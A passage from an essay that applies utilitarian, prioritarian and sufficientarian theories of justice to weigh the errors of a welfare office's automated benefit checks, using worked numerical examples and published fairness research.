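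Hanna and Olken's *Universal Basic Incomes vs. Targeted Transfers* compares such programmes with equal payments to everyone, using data from Indonesia and Peru. The error rates come from BIEN's *Study finds issues with universal basic income for developing countries* (2019), a summary from a network devoted to basic income. In both countries the transfers missed about 20% of the people who qualified, and they reached 22% and 31% of those who did not. Hanna and Olken hold the budget fixed, use a utility function to value a payment according to how poor its recipient is, and compare the totals, rather than judging the test by these percentages alone.

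In a small example, five households each have an income of 450, five each have 2,700, and the government has 1,500 to give away. If it pays every household 150, the gains in well-being, again using the logarithm, add up to 1.71. It could instead use a test that correctly picks four of the poor households but also picks one of the rich ones, and pay each of them 300. The gains would then add up to 2.15, about a quarter more, even though one poor household gets nothing. A test that missed two poor households and paid two rich ones would still do slightly better than equal payments, at 1.74. With an elasticity of 2 instead of 1, that worse test would do slightly worse than equal payments.

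Hanna and Olken similarly conclude from the real data that targeting may do substantially more good than universal payments, because it gives the poor much larger sums from the same budget. The method measures how much harm errors do, which an error rate can't show, and an aid agency can apply it just as well when machine learning picks the recipients, as it did in Togo. But the higher total doesn't help a poor household that the test missed, and Hanna and Olken acknowledge that targeting treats equally poor households differently more often than universal payments do.

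### Choosing without knowing who you will be

In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi gave an influential argument for measuring a policy by the sum of well-being. He imagined someone who has to choose between policies from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which member of society they will turn out to be.

1. A fair choice is one that a rational person would make if they were equally likely to be anyone.
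2. A rational person facing a risk chooses the option with the highest expected utility.
3. With *n* people and an equal chance of being each, expected utility is the sum of everyone's utility divided by *n*.
4. So, for a fixed population, a fair choice maximises the sum of utility.

In the running example, the chooser has a one-in-three chance of belonging to each group and a 5% chance of an error once there. If the office can eliminate the errors in only one group, a purely selfish chooser will pick group C, where an error would cause the greatest loss.

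The philosopher John Rawls used the same device but rejected the sum. He thought people behind the veil would give priority to the worst-off position. Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, show how both views fit into one formula. The chooser adds up *p*φ(*u*), where *p* is the chance of being a given person, *u* is that person's utility and φ is a function that reflects how much the chooser fears ending up badly off. If φ is a straight line, the formula gives Harsanyi's sum. If φ is the square root, a society with utilities of 2 and 2 ranks above one with 1 and 3, although the sums are equal. As the fear grows without limit, only the worst-off person counts, as in Rawls.

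Harsanyi can object that utility already includes people's dislike of risk, so bending the curve again counts that dislike twice. Amartya Sen, another economist, attacked a different step, the use of utility to measure well-being. Harsanyi's utilities represent a person's choices between gambles, and numbers that predict choices need not measure how well that person's life is going. If they don't, Harsanyi's argument doesn't show that we should add up well-being. Sen's point seems right. The veil is still a good way to stop a policymaker from favouring their own group, but it can't establish on its own how much worse an error is in C than in A.

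Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, turned the thought experiment into a rule for training prediction software. They assign a benefit *b* to each person's result, convert it to utility as *b*^α with α between 0 and 1, and take the average. The software then learns to predict as accurately as it can while keeping that average above a chosen minimum. In one of their examples, one model gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each, and another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. Someone who cares only about equality must prefer the first, although the second gives four people at least 0.1 more and one person only 0.02 less. With α = 0.5, the average utility is 0.89 for the first and 1.00 for the second.

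In their experiments, a higher minimum made predictions less accurate but consistently narrowed the gaps in false positive and false negative rates between social groups. For the welfare office, though, the rule's usefulness depends on its benefit figures. Heidari and colleagues mostly let the benefit depend only on the true and predicted results, as in Wilms and Heitz's four-value table. Their method also allows benefits to depend on other facts about a person, and the office would need that option to include income.

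Liang and Lu find that this approach conflicts with equal error rates. Suppose 80% of one group of patients need a treatment and 80% of another group do not, and a doctor knows only which group each patient belongs to. A doctor who wants to make as many correct decisions as possible will treat everyone in the first group and no one in the second, and will be right 80% of the time. Equal error rates require the same chance of treatment in both groups, and then only half the decisions are right. Liang and Lu prove that for any designer who maximises welfare and any designer who imposes one of the standard fairness constraints, there is some population on which the two disagree.

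The example depends on counting an unnecessary treatment and a missed one as equally bad. If a missed treatment is more than four times as bad as an unnecessary one, the welfare-maximiser will treat everybody, and the error rates will be equal. Liang and Lu conclude only that equal error rates need some justification other than the veil, not that they are misguided.

Kasy (2024) is more critical, arguing in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality* that most definitions of algorithmic fairness treat bias as a departure from the decision-maker's own goal, such as profit. In one of his examples, a company's software passes over employees who are likely to have caring duties, and an economist finds no bias because the software maximises profit as intended. Kasy would instead ask how the decisions affect people's welfare. A welfare office could pass the economist's test by flagging whichever households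 save it the most money, regardless of what happens to group C.

### Can anyone compare well-being between people?

An old objection, which the economist Lionel Robbins pressed in the 1930s, is that no observation can show that 300 means more to one person than to another. People's choices show how they rank their own options. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten would leave those choices the same, so the auditor can't tell from them which scale is right. The figure of 4.8 depends on using the same curve for every household, but real households with equal incomes differ. For example, one may include a disabled child whose care costs 200 a month.

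The objection weakens precise claims about individuals more than it weakens comparisons between large groups. To overturn the ranking of A and C, the auditor would have to believe that money affects people in group A, on average, at least 4.8 times as strongly as it would affect people in group C at the same income. Nothing in the example suggests that, and unusual needs are at least as likely to make the error worse for group C. Surveys provide some independent evidence. HM Treasury also lets analysts value policies by their effect on how satisfied people say they are with their lives, although this assumes that people use the answer scale in roughly the same way.

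Refusing to compare people would not help the auditor much either. Adding up money assumes that 300 counts the same for everyone, and adding up errors assumes that an error does too. Both assumptions are also comparisons between people, and less plausible than the ones the auditor would be trying to avoid.

### Does it matter who pays?

Rawls objected that utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons. A person can sensibly accept a painful operation for better health later. But when an office accepts losses in group C in exchange for gains in group A, the losses fall on people who do not receive the gains.

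Suppose a new version of the check would eliminate all 500 errors in group A and cause 100 more in group C. The gain is 52.7 units of well-being and the loss is 51.1, so the change would raise total well-being. Many people would still hesitate, since 100 more families would have to live on 450 for a month to spare 500 families a fairly mild inconvenience. With enough households in group A, adding up gains and losses would justify almost any loss in group C.

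A utilitarian has several replies. The sum already counts each family in C almost five times as heavily as one in A, so it hardly neglects them. It also leaves out evictions and lost jobs, and including even a few of these would reverse the result. The office could also compensate the losers. Groups A and C together would lose 120,000 less in wrongly stopped payments than before, far more than it would take to cover 100 missing payments. As Hammitt and Treich explain, cost-benefit analysis relies on such compensation being possible but doesn't require anyone to pay it. That is a weakness when the losers are dependent households, who have little power to insist on payment. The utilitarian can recommend paying, because 300 does more good in group C than almost anywhere else, but has to judge the change by what the office will actually do.

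The critic still has to say which exchanges are acceptable. Few people would keep 500 errors in group A to prevent a single extra error in group C, if that error meant no more than a hard month for the family. Most critics will agree to the change at some number of extra errors in group C between one and 100. They then accept some rate of exchange between the groups, and they disagree with the utilitarian about whether 4.8 is high enough.

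## Giving priority to the worse off

For a utilitarian, an error in group C counts 4.8 times as much as one in group A because it does 4.8 times as much harm. Derek Parfit's lecture *Equality or Priority?* describes a view on which it counts more than 4.8 times as much. He called this the Priority View: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." Philosophers now usually call it *prioritarianism*. Applied to errors, it means that a loss of a given size is worse when it falls on someone whose life is already worse.

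Parfit borrows an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who imagines having one healthy child and one with a painful disability. The family can move to the city, where the disabled child can get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child will flourish. Parfit gives the healthy child a well-being of 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the disabled child 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb. The suburb has the higher total, 34 against 30. Nagel thinks it is more urgent to help the disabled child, even though that child would gain less from the city than the healthy child would from the suburb. He allows that other considerations could outweigh this urgency.

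The numbers in this example have to be units of well-being. If they were units of money, a utilitarian could agree with Nagel simply because money usually does more good for people who have less.

Prioritarians care about how badly off people are in absolute terms and do not object to inequality as such. Parfit compares the worse off to mountaineers, who find it harder to breathe the higher they climb and would find it just as hard if nobody were below them. In the same way, the importance of a lost payment in group C depends on how those households live, and would be the same if groups A and B did not exist.

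Giving priority to the worse off affects how we judge equal error rates. Suppose the false positive rate were 8% in group C and 5% in group A. The office could equalise the rates by wrongly stopping 300 more payments in group A, which would help no one. People who think inequality is bad in itself have to admit that this would be an improvement in one respect, even if they would never recommend it. Parfit calls this the Levelling Down Objection, and it does not apply to prioritarians. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) lists the related criticism that the usual fairness measures, by requiring equality between groups, can sometimes harm the marginalised ones.

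### The formula

Matthew Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, expresses prioritarianism as a sum. If *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are the well-being of each person, the best outcome is the one with the highest

*g*(*w*₁) + *g*(*w*₂) + … + *g*(*w*ₙ).

The function *g* is strictly increasing, so more well-being always counts as better, and strictly concave, so each further unit adds less than the one before. The square root is a simple example. An error lowers the well-being of a household in group C from 0.629 to 0.118, so the weighted loss is √0.629 − √0.118, or 0.450.

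| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being lost per error | 0.105 | 0.357 | 0.511 |
| Compared with A | 1 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| Average weight of each unit lost | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Compared with A | 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Weighted loss per error | 0.038 | 0.209 | 0.450 |
| Compared with A | 1 | 5.6 | 12 |

When each loses the same 300, a household in group B loses 3.4 times as much well-being as one in group A. Each unit of well-being lost in group B then counts 1.6 times as much. Together these give the ratio of 5.6, and the same two steps give 12 for group C.

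The higher ratio changes the verdict on the new version of the check, which would prevent 500 errors in group A and cause 100 more in group C. The utilitarian narrowly approved of it, since they would accept up to 103 extra errors in group C in return for the 500. With the square root, the gain is 18.8 and the loss is 45.0, so the office should keep the old version. A prioritarian who uses this function would accept at most 41 extra errors.

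Adler defends the extra weight with the Pigou-Dalton principle from economics. Suppose a policy takes some well-being from Ahmed, who is better off, and gives exactly the same amount to Bogart, who is worse off. The gap between them shrinks and nobody else is affected. Adler thinks this is an improvement. Ahmed's loss and Bogart's gain are the same size, so the two men differ only in how well off they are, and he argues that this difference should affect the decision. A utilitarian will answer that the auditor already took it into account when working out how much each man would gain or lose. Neither side has much further argument to offer, but Adler's principle requires only that Bogart's gain count for more than Ahmed's loss, without specifying how much more.

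Prioritarianism is also fairly easy to use. To compare an error in C with one in A, the office needs to know only about those households. Someone who objects to inequality itself would also have to ask how each loss changes the distribution across the whole population. Adler counts needing less information as a practical advantage that the prioritarian sum shares with the utilitarian sum.

### How much priority

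Researchers often use a family of functions in which a single parameter, γ (gamma), sets the strength of the priority. The function *g*(*w*) is *w*^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), or the logarithm of *w* when γ is 1. *When to Ask a Question* (2026), a paper on generative AI tools, uses a family of this kind. At γ = 0, the family gives the utilitarian sum, and at γ = 1 it ranks outcomes by the product of everyone's utilities. The square root corresponds to γ = 0.5.

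| γ | An error in B, compared with A | An error in C, compared with A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian) | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 (square root) | 5.6 | 12 |
| 1 (logarithm) | 9.2 | 31 |
| 2 | 25 | 252 |

Nagel's family example shows how much depends on this choice. A prioritarian parent would still move to the suburb if γ were 0.5 or 1, and the city becomes slightly better only when γ is about 2. Unlike the elasticity for money, γ can't be estimated from how people insure and save, because nobody can observe how much more a unit of well-being matters when a poor person loses it. Parfit admits that we must simply use our judgement.

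*g* need not belong to this family. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026), which discusses how to allocate ventilators, lets aversion to inequality vary with how well off everyone is. Under one of its principles, a planner who would trade an equal outcome for a particular unequal one must still be willing to make that trade when everyone is worse off by the same proportion.

The results also depend on setting zero well-being at an income of 400, because a household in group C that loses a payment falls close to that level. If zero were at 100, the square root would make an error in C count 6.7 times as much as one in A, rather than 12 times. Below 400 the square root is undefined, so the auditor would need another function for a household with an income of 390. The figure of 12 is therefore best read as an illustration. An auditor who used this method in practice should publish results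 for several values of γ and more than one zero point.

### Does this count poverty twice?

The logarithm already makes the loss in group C larger because those households are poor, and the square root makes it larger again, apparently for the same reason. Many people suspect a mistake when they first see the formula.

Parfit answers by separating two claims. The first is that resources have diminishing marginal utility. This is a generalisation about how much people benefit from resources, and it has exceptions, since a better-off person can sometimes get more out of a resource. The second is that utility has "diminishing marginal moral importance", which is a moral claim about how much a benefit of a given size matters.

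The difference is easier to see with a loss that doesn't involve money. Suppose the afternoon in a queue from the earlier example lowers everyone's well-being by 0.1 units. These losses are equal without applying the logarithm, so a utilitarian would be indifferent between sparing a person in group A and sparing one in group C. With the square root, the wait counts 1.8 times as much in group C as in group A.

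Even supporters can blur the two steps. In Duke Law's *A more ethical approach to valuing government policies* (2026), Adler introduces his approach by saying that "A dollar isn't worth the same to everyone." Every utilitarian agrees with that. He disagrees with them only later in the article, when he complains that they ignore how fairly well-being is distributed.

Some calculations do count priority twice. If an auditor estimates the value of money from tax rates, which partly reflect how much governments think they owe the poor, the estimate may already include some priority, and applying a square root would count it again. Readers can't detect this mistake from the final ratios, because a utilitarian who assumes an elasticity of 1.6 would judge an error in C to be 12.6 times as bad as one in A, close to the prioritarian's 12. Publishing the unweighted well-being losses, as in the table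 above, lets readers check each step separately.

Some sceptics doubt that the second step makes sense. They suggest that if helping a poor person improves the outcome more, that may just mean the person benefited more. Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, replies that egalitarians too could then disagree with utilitarians only about who benefits most. That seems hard to accept, since both sides evidently understand what they are arguing about.

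### A bad month or a bad life

So far, "worse off" has meant worse off this month. A young engineer between jobs might have 750 this month, like everyone in group C, but live as people in group A do for the rest of her life. If the office wrongly stops her payment, should her loss get the same priority as that of someone who has been poor since birth?

Parfit lists three groups who might deserve priority: people who are worse off over their whole lives, people who are worse off at the time, and people with more urgent needs. He imagines a choice between treating a painful illness that sometimes afflicts the rich and paying for sports grounds or seaside holidays for the poor. Even if the treatment brought little relief and everyone involved would prefer the holiday, some people would put the illness first. Parfit considers this view reasonable but different from his own, because it gives priority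 to needs rather than to people.

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses whether treatments are worth their cost to the health service, takes an approach close to that third idea. It gives extra weight to health gains for patients with severe conditions, and it judges severity by how much future health those patients stand to lose. This resembles prioritarianism applied only to health. Other hardships don't count, so a rich patient with a deadly cancer gets extra weight that a poor patient with a mild illness does not.

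Adler argues for assessing well-being over whole lives. In the formula, this means adding up each person's well-being over all their months before applying *g*, whereas the monthly version applies *g* to each month and then adds up the results. The order matters a great deal when an error is brief. Suppose each household counts as one person and everyone lives for 600 months as an adult.

| Who suffers the error | Monthly priority, compared with A | Lifetime priority, compared with A |
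|---|---|---|
| Someone in group C all their life | 12 | 8.7 |
| The engineer, in group C this month only | 12 | 4.8 |

On the lifetime view, the engineer's loss gets no extra priority, because she is no worse off over her life than people in group A. Her loss still counts 4.8 times as much as an error in group A, because losing 300 this month hurts her that much more. The lifelong poor person keeps some priority, but less than before, because one month is a small part of a life and the loss no longer takes anyone close to zero.

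Adler argues that much of what makes a life go well, such as a friendship or an achievement, takes years, so it is often unclear how well off a person is at a given moment. This is a stronger argument against judging people by the minute than by the month, because a month is long enough for a household that can't buy food to be badly off.

His other argument is more persuasive here. Suppose the office pays a household in group B 300 too little in March and 300 too much in April, so it lives on 700 and then 1,300. Now suppose the office underpays one household in March and gives the extra 300 to a different household in April. The monthly formula gives both cases the same score because the same monthly incomes occur in each. But the household that went short gets its money back only in the first case. Monthly prioritarians are therefore open to Rawls's complaint about the distinction between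 persons.

The philosopher Dennis McKerlie defends giving some priority to people who are badly off now. He describes immigrants who grew up in severe poverty and now run modestly successful shops in a poor neighbourhood. The shopkeepers may have had worse lives overall, but McKerlie thinks a special concern with poverty applies to their poor neighbours. Adler replies that money does more good for people who have little of it at the time, so someone who gives priority to people with worse lives overall can often favour the neighbours too. Parfit also describes people who give weight both to how someone's life goes as a whole and to how badly off they are when help arrives.

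Adler's reply covers most of what a welfare office has to decide. The office's harder problem is that it knows this month's income but very little about anyone's life. Age, disability and years spent on benefits would give it a rough idea of who is poor for a long time. Without that information, it will give the engineer the same priority as someone who has never had more than 750 a month.

### The case of one person

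*Why it matters that some are worse off than others* (Otsuka and Voorhoeve, 2009) rejects the priority view because of what it implies in cases that involve only one person. Parfit restates the objection with a man called Tom, who is equally likely to be very badly off, at 10, or very well off, at 80. We must choose how to help him before we find out which, and we cannot ask him. One option would raise him from 10 to 20 if he is badly off, and the other from 80 to 91 if he is well off.

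Tom's expected benefit is 5 from the first option and 5.5 from the second, so the second is better for him in expectation. With the square root, the figures become 0.65 and 0.30, so the prioritarian chooses the first. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think it would be reasonable to choose the second. Nobody else's interests are at stake, and if Tom turns out to be badly off, we can tell him that we gave him the better chance.

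When two people's interests conflict, Otsuka and Voorhoeve would help the worse-off one even if this lowered total well-being. In their view, utilitarians treat such a conflict as if it were a choice within one life, and prioritarians make the reverse mistake.

Parfit replies by adding a second man, Ted. One man is at 10 and the other at 80, and each is equally likely to be the one at 10. We can again help whoever is badly off or give a slightly larger benefit to whoever is well off. Here Otsuka agrees that we should help the one who is badly off. But Tom's chances are the same as when he was alone, and he could make the same complaint if we chose the other option. Otsuka can answer that with two men, someone is certain to be badly off. Parfit doesn't think certainty can matter so much. If an act is right because it is sure to have a better effect, it should also be right when it has an even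 chance of the same effect.

He also points out that people are often more cautious on someone else's behalf than that person would be. A doctor who can't wake a patient may reasonably guard against the worst result, even if the patient could rationally have taken the gamble. When the patient is awake and wants to gamble, the doctor should respect that. Prioritarians can agree, since they may also believe in respecting people's choices.

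Parfit's last example compares two worlds, each with no inequality among its people. In one, fifteen people each suffer a hundred years of agony. In the other, a billion people each suffer one minute of it. The second world contains somewhat more agony in total, but the first is surely worse. A dislike of inequality can't explain why, whereas prioritarians can point to how terrible the fifteen lives are. The example is powerful but not decisive, because someone might think that a minute of agony is too different in kind from a century of it for the two to be added up.

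The dispute changes little for the welfare office. Thousands of households compete for its limited budget for preventing errors, and everyone in the dispute except the utilitarian would give group C extra weight. The dispute matters more for software that serves one person, such as an app that warns a patient about drug interactions. For such software, the objection seems right whenever the patient can choose which errors to risk. Adler adds that every non-utilitarian view faces a version of this problem once outcomes are uncertain.

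### Maximin and the difference principle

As γ grows, one error in group C eventually outweighs any given number of errors in group A. The limit is *maximin*, the rule of making the worst-off person as well off as possible. Taken literally, maximin would show no improvement if the office prevented 499 of the 500 errors in group C, because one household would still be living on 450. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) notes a similar weakness in both maximin and the product of utilities, since one person with zero welfare makes the whole score zero regardless of everyone else's welfare.

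A refinement called *leximin* breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on, so it does count those 499 households. But it still gives absolute priority to the worse off. Adler objects that it would spare one badly off person a tiny loss even if that meant enormous losses for any number of people who are better off. Leximin would prevent one error in group C rather than all 500 in group A, whereas most people would first want to know how bad that one month would be.

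Rawls's *difference principle*, the best-known relative of maximin, permits social and economic inequalities only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society. Rawls meant it for the basic design of a society, and only after equal liberties and fair equality of opportunity were secured. Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, applies it to algorithms. He recommends finding out which kind of error most affects people's welfare, watching that error rate most closely, and choosing the system that gives the worst off the highest welfare in absolute terms.

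Buijsman discusses Zou and Khern-am-nuai's study of mortgage applications. Training a model to be less biased raised the number of Black applicants it approved from 4,722 to 12,494. The overall false positive rate, here the share of people unable to repay whom the model approves, rose by 362%. An auditor interested in equal access to credit would welcome the change, but Buijsman asks whether Black applicants ended up better off once the defaults are included. If they did, the loss of accuracy was worth it. If the bad loans did more harm than the good ones did good, the bank should use the more accurate model. For lung cancer, he expects missed cases to do more harm than false alarms, at least where doctors run further tests before treatment, so he would compare false negative rates instead.

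This is a sensible way to choose between fairness measures, because it starts from what happens to people. It also takes account of people with low incomes, whom Buijsman thinks researchers have neglected by concentrating on traits such as race and sex. But someone has to decide who the worst off are. In a hospital they could be the sickest patients or the poorest members of society, and he chooses the poorest. In the mortgage case he uses Black applicants, though he concedes that they may not be exactly the same group as the worst off. Some will be richer than many white applicants.

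### What group averages hide

Published fairness criteria often have this difficulty. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) defines a maximin and a prioritarian criterion on the expected utility of groups. Maximin favours the decision rule that gives the worst-off group the highest average utility. The prioritarian criterion adds up the group averages, giving the worst-off group an extra weight *k* greater than 1. These criteria have an advantage over equal error rates because making one group worse off can never by itself count as progress. However, they give priority to groups, while the view Parfit described gives priority to individual people.

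Suppose the office compares two districts of equal size. In the north, half the households are like those in group A and half are like those in group C. In the south, all the households are like those in group B. Average well-being without errors is 1.32 in the north and 0.92 in the south, so the south gets the extra weight. If *k* is 2, an error in the south counts as 0.71, and an error that hits one of the poorest households in the north counts as 0.51. If the office instead applies the square root to each household, the northern error is more than twice as bad. The group criterion therefore gives priority to the better-off family because its neighbours are poorer on average.

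Averages also don't show how concentrated the losses are. The 500 errors in group C lower the group's average well-being from 0.629 to 0.603. The average would fall by the same amount if the office took about 19 from each of the 10,000 households. Few people would consider the two cases equally bad, and the individual formula gives a weighted loss of 225 when 500 households lose 300 each, compared with 163 when every household loses about 19.

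A welfare office already has each household's income, so it can apply the formula to individuals and avoid both problems. A lender that knows applicants' race but has poor data on their wealth may have to work with groups. It can at least divide those groups by income too, which would have separated the two kinds of household in the north.

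## Keeping everyone above a minimum

Under prioritarianism, errors in group A always have some weight, so enough of them will outweigh an error in group C. With the square root, it takes 12. Some people think that no number of mild inconveniences should outweigh a family going hungry. *Sufficientarianism* can support this view, because it holds that people having enough matters especially, or is the only thing that matters.

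The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who started the modern debate in 1987, called this the "doctrine of sufficiency". He wrote then that inequality among people who all have enough is "of no moral consequence". In *On Inequality* (2015), he says more mildly that it would be "of no special or deliberate concern". As Shields (2012) notes in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, Frankfurt thinks people have enough money when they are content with what they have, or could reasonably be. They may still be unhappy, but not because they lack money.

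Paula Casal's 2007 article *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* separates two claims that Frankfurt treats as one. The *positive thesis*, which egalitarians and prioritarians can accept, is that it is especially important for people to live above a certain threshold. The controversial claim is the *negative thesis*, that once people are above the threshold, further principles of distribution, such as equality and priority, no longer apply. A sufficientarian who holds the negative thesis can still think it good to make well-off people better off, while denying that the less rich among them have a stronger claim to the benefit.

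### The case for stopping priority at some level

Crisp (2003) defends the negative thesis with an example in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*. Ten people have a well-being of 1, and 15,000 people have 98. We can either relieve the pain of the ten, raising each to 51, or give each of the 15,000 a very good chocolate, raising each to 99. Crisp gives the step from 1 to 2 a weight of 100, the next step 99, and so on down to 3 for the step from 98 to 99. Relieving the pain then scores 37,750 and the chocolates score 45,000, so a prioritarian who uses these weights must choose the chocolates.

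One way out would be to count each additional rich person for less. Crisp rejects this because of his Beverly Hills case, in which we can give fine wine either to ten rich people at a welfare level of 80 or to 10,000 super-rich people at 90. Ignoring nearly all of the 10,000 to benefit the ten seems absurd to him. Even if the groups were the same size and would benefit equally, he sees no reason to favour the rich over the super-rich.

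Crisp concludes that giving priority to the worse off expresses compassion, and that this compassion ends once someone has enough. He imagines an impartial spectator who puts herself in everyone's place and feels more concern for people the worse off they are, up to a threshold. Non-trivial benefits to people below the threshold take absolute priority over benefits to people above it. Below the threshold, a benefit matters more the worse off the recipients are, the more of them there are, and the larger the benefit is. Above it, nobody has priority, and Crisp suggests that utilitarianism could apply.

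A prioritarian can explain the Beverly Hills case by choosing a function *g* that is almost straight at high levels, so that priority among the rich is too slight to notice. The chocolates case is harder to explain, because many small benefits still add up to more than a few large ones. So it is the better argument for a threshold, although it counts equally against utilitarianism.

### Where harm jumps

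A minimum fits some errors better than a smooth curve does. Suppose rent, food and heating cost a household 800 a month, and its landlord evicts anyone who can't pay in full. If its income falls from 1,000 to 800, it gives up some comforts. If it loses another 100, it may lose the flat. The logarithm puts the loss of well-being at 0.22 for the first fall and 0.13 for the second, although the second is worse. Medicine can work the same way, since a patient with 50 to spend can't buy a course of antibiotics that costs 60.

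These jumps do not prove that sufficientarians are right, because a utilitarian can count the eviction as a further loss and agree that the last 100 matters most. The jumps show that an error can do much more harm at certain points, whereas sufficientarians claim that harm of a given size matters more below the line. But a welfare office usually knows more about rents and food prices than about anyone's well-being, so a minimum may be the more practical tool even for a utilitarian.

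A minimum can also suit an institution whose main task is something else. Daoud, Herlitz and Subramanian (2020), in *Combining distributive ethics and causal inference*, compare four ethical theories as guides for the International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in economic trouble. They judge that sufficientarianism fits the Fund's economic mission best while also limiting the harm its policies do to health. A welfare office could look for savings as long as it kept every household above the minimum. That rule gives little guidance when many households are already below it.

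### Counting heads or measuring shortfalls

Group C is in that position if the minimum is 800, because its households have only 750 even when the office makes no mistake. An auditor could count the households that each group's errors push below the minimum (a *headcount*), or measure how much further below it the errors leave people (a *shortfall*). Here a household's shortfall is the difference in well-being between an income of 800 and its own income. This equals ln(800/income), or zero for households at or above 800.

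| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income before the error | 3,000 | 1,000 | 750 |
| Income after the error | 2,700 | 700 | 450 |
| Households newly below 800 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Shortfall added per error | 0 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| Shortfall added by 500 errors | 0 | 67 | 255 |

The errors in group C add nothing to the headcount, because the 500 households there were already below 800 before they lost another 300. If a new version of the check eliminated all 500 errors in B but doubled those in C to 1,000, the headcount would fall by 500. A manager with a headcount target would therefore have a reason to let errors fall on people who are already poor.

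The headcount can also favour taking money from the very poor. Moving 100 from a household with 450 to one with 700 lifts the second to 800, so one fewer household is below the minimum. The philosopher Dale Dorsey calls such cases "upward transfers". Both Casal, a critic of sufficientarianism, and Robert Huseby, a defender, reject headcounts as a guide to redistribution.

Measuring shortfalls fixes this problem. An error in B lowers the household's well-being by 0.36 units, but only the last 0.13 falls below the minimum. In C the household is already below the minimum, so the whole loss counts, and the gap grows from 0.06 to 0.58. An auditor who thinks deep shortfalls are especially bad could square each gap before adding them up, and an error in C would then count about 18 times as much as one in B.

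Even if the check worked perfectly, the 10,000 households in C would have a combined shortfall of 645, twice what all the errors add. An audit of errors would miss this, but the shortfall measure includes it. A sufficientarian may well tell the office to raise the benefit before improving the software.

Headcounts are still useful when the harm is all or nothing, as with eviction. The auditor should then directly count the families who lose their homes. Some families in group C manage to keep a flat on 750 a month, and the error may cause them to lose it.

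### Losses above the line

Casal objects mainly to the negative thesis. She concludes, as Farrelly (2007) reports in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?*, that principles of sufficiency can supplement those of equality and priority but cannot replace them. Even if it is especially important for everyone to have enough, what happens above that level may still matter.

Suppose an error costs one household 300 out of 1,150 and another 300 out of 3,000. Both remain above the minimum of 800, so neither has a shortfall. Yet the poorer household must cut its spending by about a quarter, and it seems wrong to let the office treat the two errors alike. Crisp can avoid this result by applying utilitarianism above the minimum, since the poorer household loses more well-being. But if the two losses of well-being were equal, he would have no reason to protect the poorer household first.

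Absolute priority for people below the line causes more trouble. If one error cuts a household's income from 3,000 to 850 and another cuts a different household's from 790 to 750, the first does about 24 times as much damage to well-being, but only the second adds to anyone's shortfall below the line. Crisp sets a threshold of 25 and discusses a similar choice between raising one person from 22 to 24 and raising a whole group from 26 to 100. His principle favours the one person however large the group is, which he accepts because there is "something special" about helping the worst off. A government that followed the principle could spend everything it had on ever harder cases below the line, such as people with rare diseases, leaving nothing for anyone else.

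In *Sufficiency or Priority?*, Benbaji describes the basic idea more modestly, saying that someone below the threshold should have at least some priority, though not necessarily absolute priority, over someone above it. In *The Doctrine of Sufficiency*, he still holds that benefiting people is especially important only when they are badly off.

In *Reply to Critics*, Shields (2017) drops the negative thesis, keeps the positive thesis, and adds a *shift thesis*, the claim that the strength of our reasons to help someone changes abruptly once that person has enough. Timmer (2021) accordingly defines sufficientarianism as the positive thesis combined with either the negative thesis or the shift thesis. A simple version of the shift thesis would multiply well-being lost below 800 by five and count other losses once. An error in B would then be 8 times as bad as one in A, and an error in C 24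 times as bad. Errors in A would still count, so 25 of them would outweigh one in C.

Shields gives two explanations of why such a shift might occur. The first is that some reasons can be satisfied completely. If the reason to help a family is that its members are hungry, that reason disappears when they have enough to eat, though there may be other reasons to help them further. The second is that one reason may weaken as a person gains more while another stays equally strong. The weakening reason decides the matter until it is no stronger than the constant one, and after that the constant one does.

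The appeal to hunger is the stronger explanation. If two reasons both favour helping the same person, we would naturally add them together, and their sum would decline smoothly, with no shift. The second explanation works better when the reasons conflict. Shields uses it to ask when parents are good enough to keep a child whom someone else could raise better, weighing the child's interest against the parents'. For the welfare office, the benefit of phoning a household before stopping its payment falls as income rises, while the cost of the call stays the same, so at some income the call stops being worthwhile. But that point would move if calls became cheaper, so it does not establish when a household has enough.

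Lasse Nielsen objects that if other reasons can outweigh sufficiency, Shields has abandoned the conviction that securing enough is paramount. Shields did so deliberately, because he does not believe that relieving even a tiny disadvantage could matter more than every other benefit. He seems right, and so the charge of inflexibility does not count against every sufficientarian view. Letting other reasons outweigh sufficiency also brings the shift version much closer to prioritarianism, which also gives extra but limited weight to the worse off.

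### Where to draw the line

Critics call any such minimum arbitrary. In the running example, setting it at 800 instead of 790 completely changes the result.

| Minimum income | New cases in A, B and C | Shortfall added per error in B | Shortfall added per error in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0, 0 and 500 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 725 | 0, 500 and 500 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| 800 | 0, 500 and 0 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| 1,100 | 0, 0 and 0 | 0.36 | 0.51 |

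In a headcount of incomes with a minimum of 700, all the new cases are in group C, and with 800 they are all in group B. With 1,100 there are none, although the office has wrongly stopped 1,500 payments. The shortfall measure is much steadier. It ranks C above B at every minimum in the table, and with a minimum of 3,000 or more it would give the same figures as the aggregate view. The headcount's sensitivity to the chosen minimum is a strong reason not to use it.

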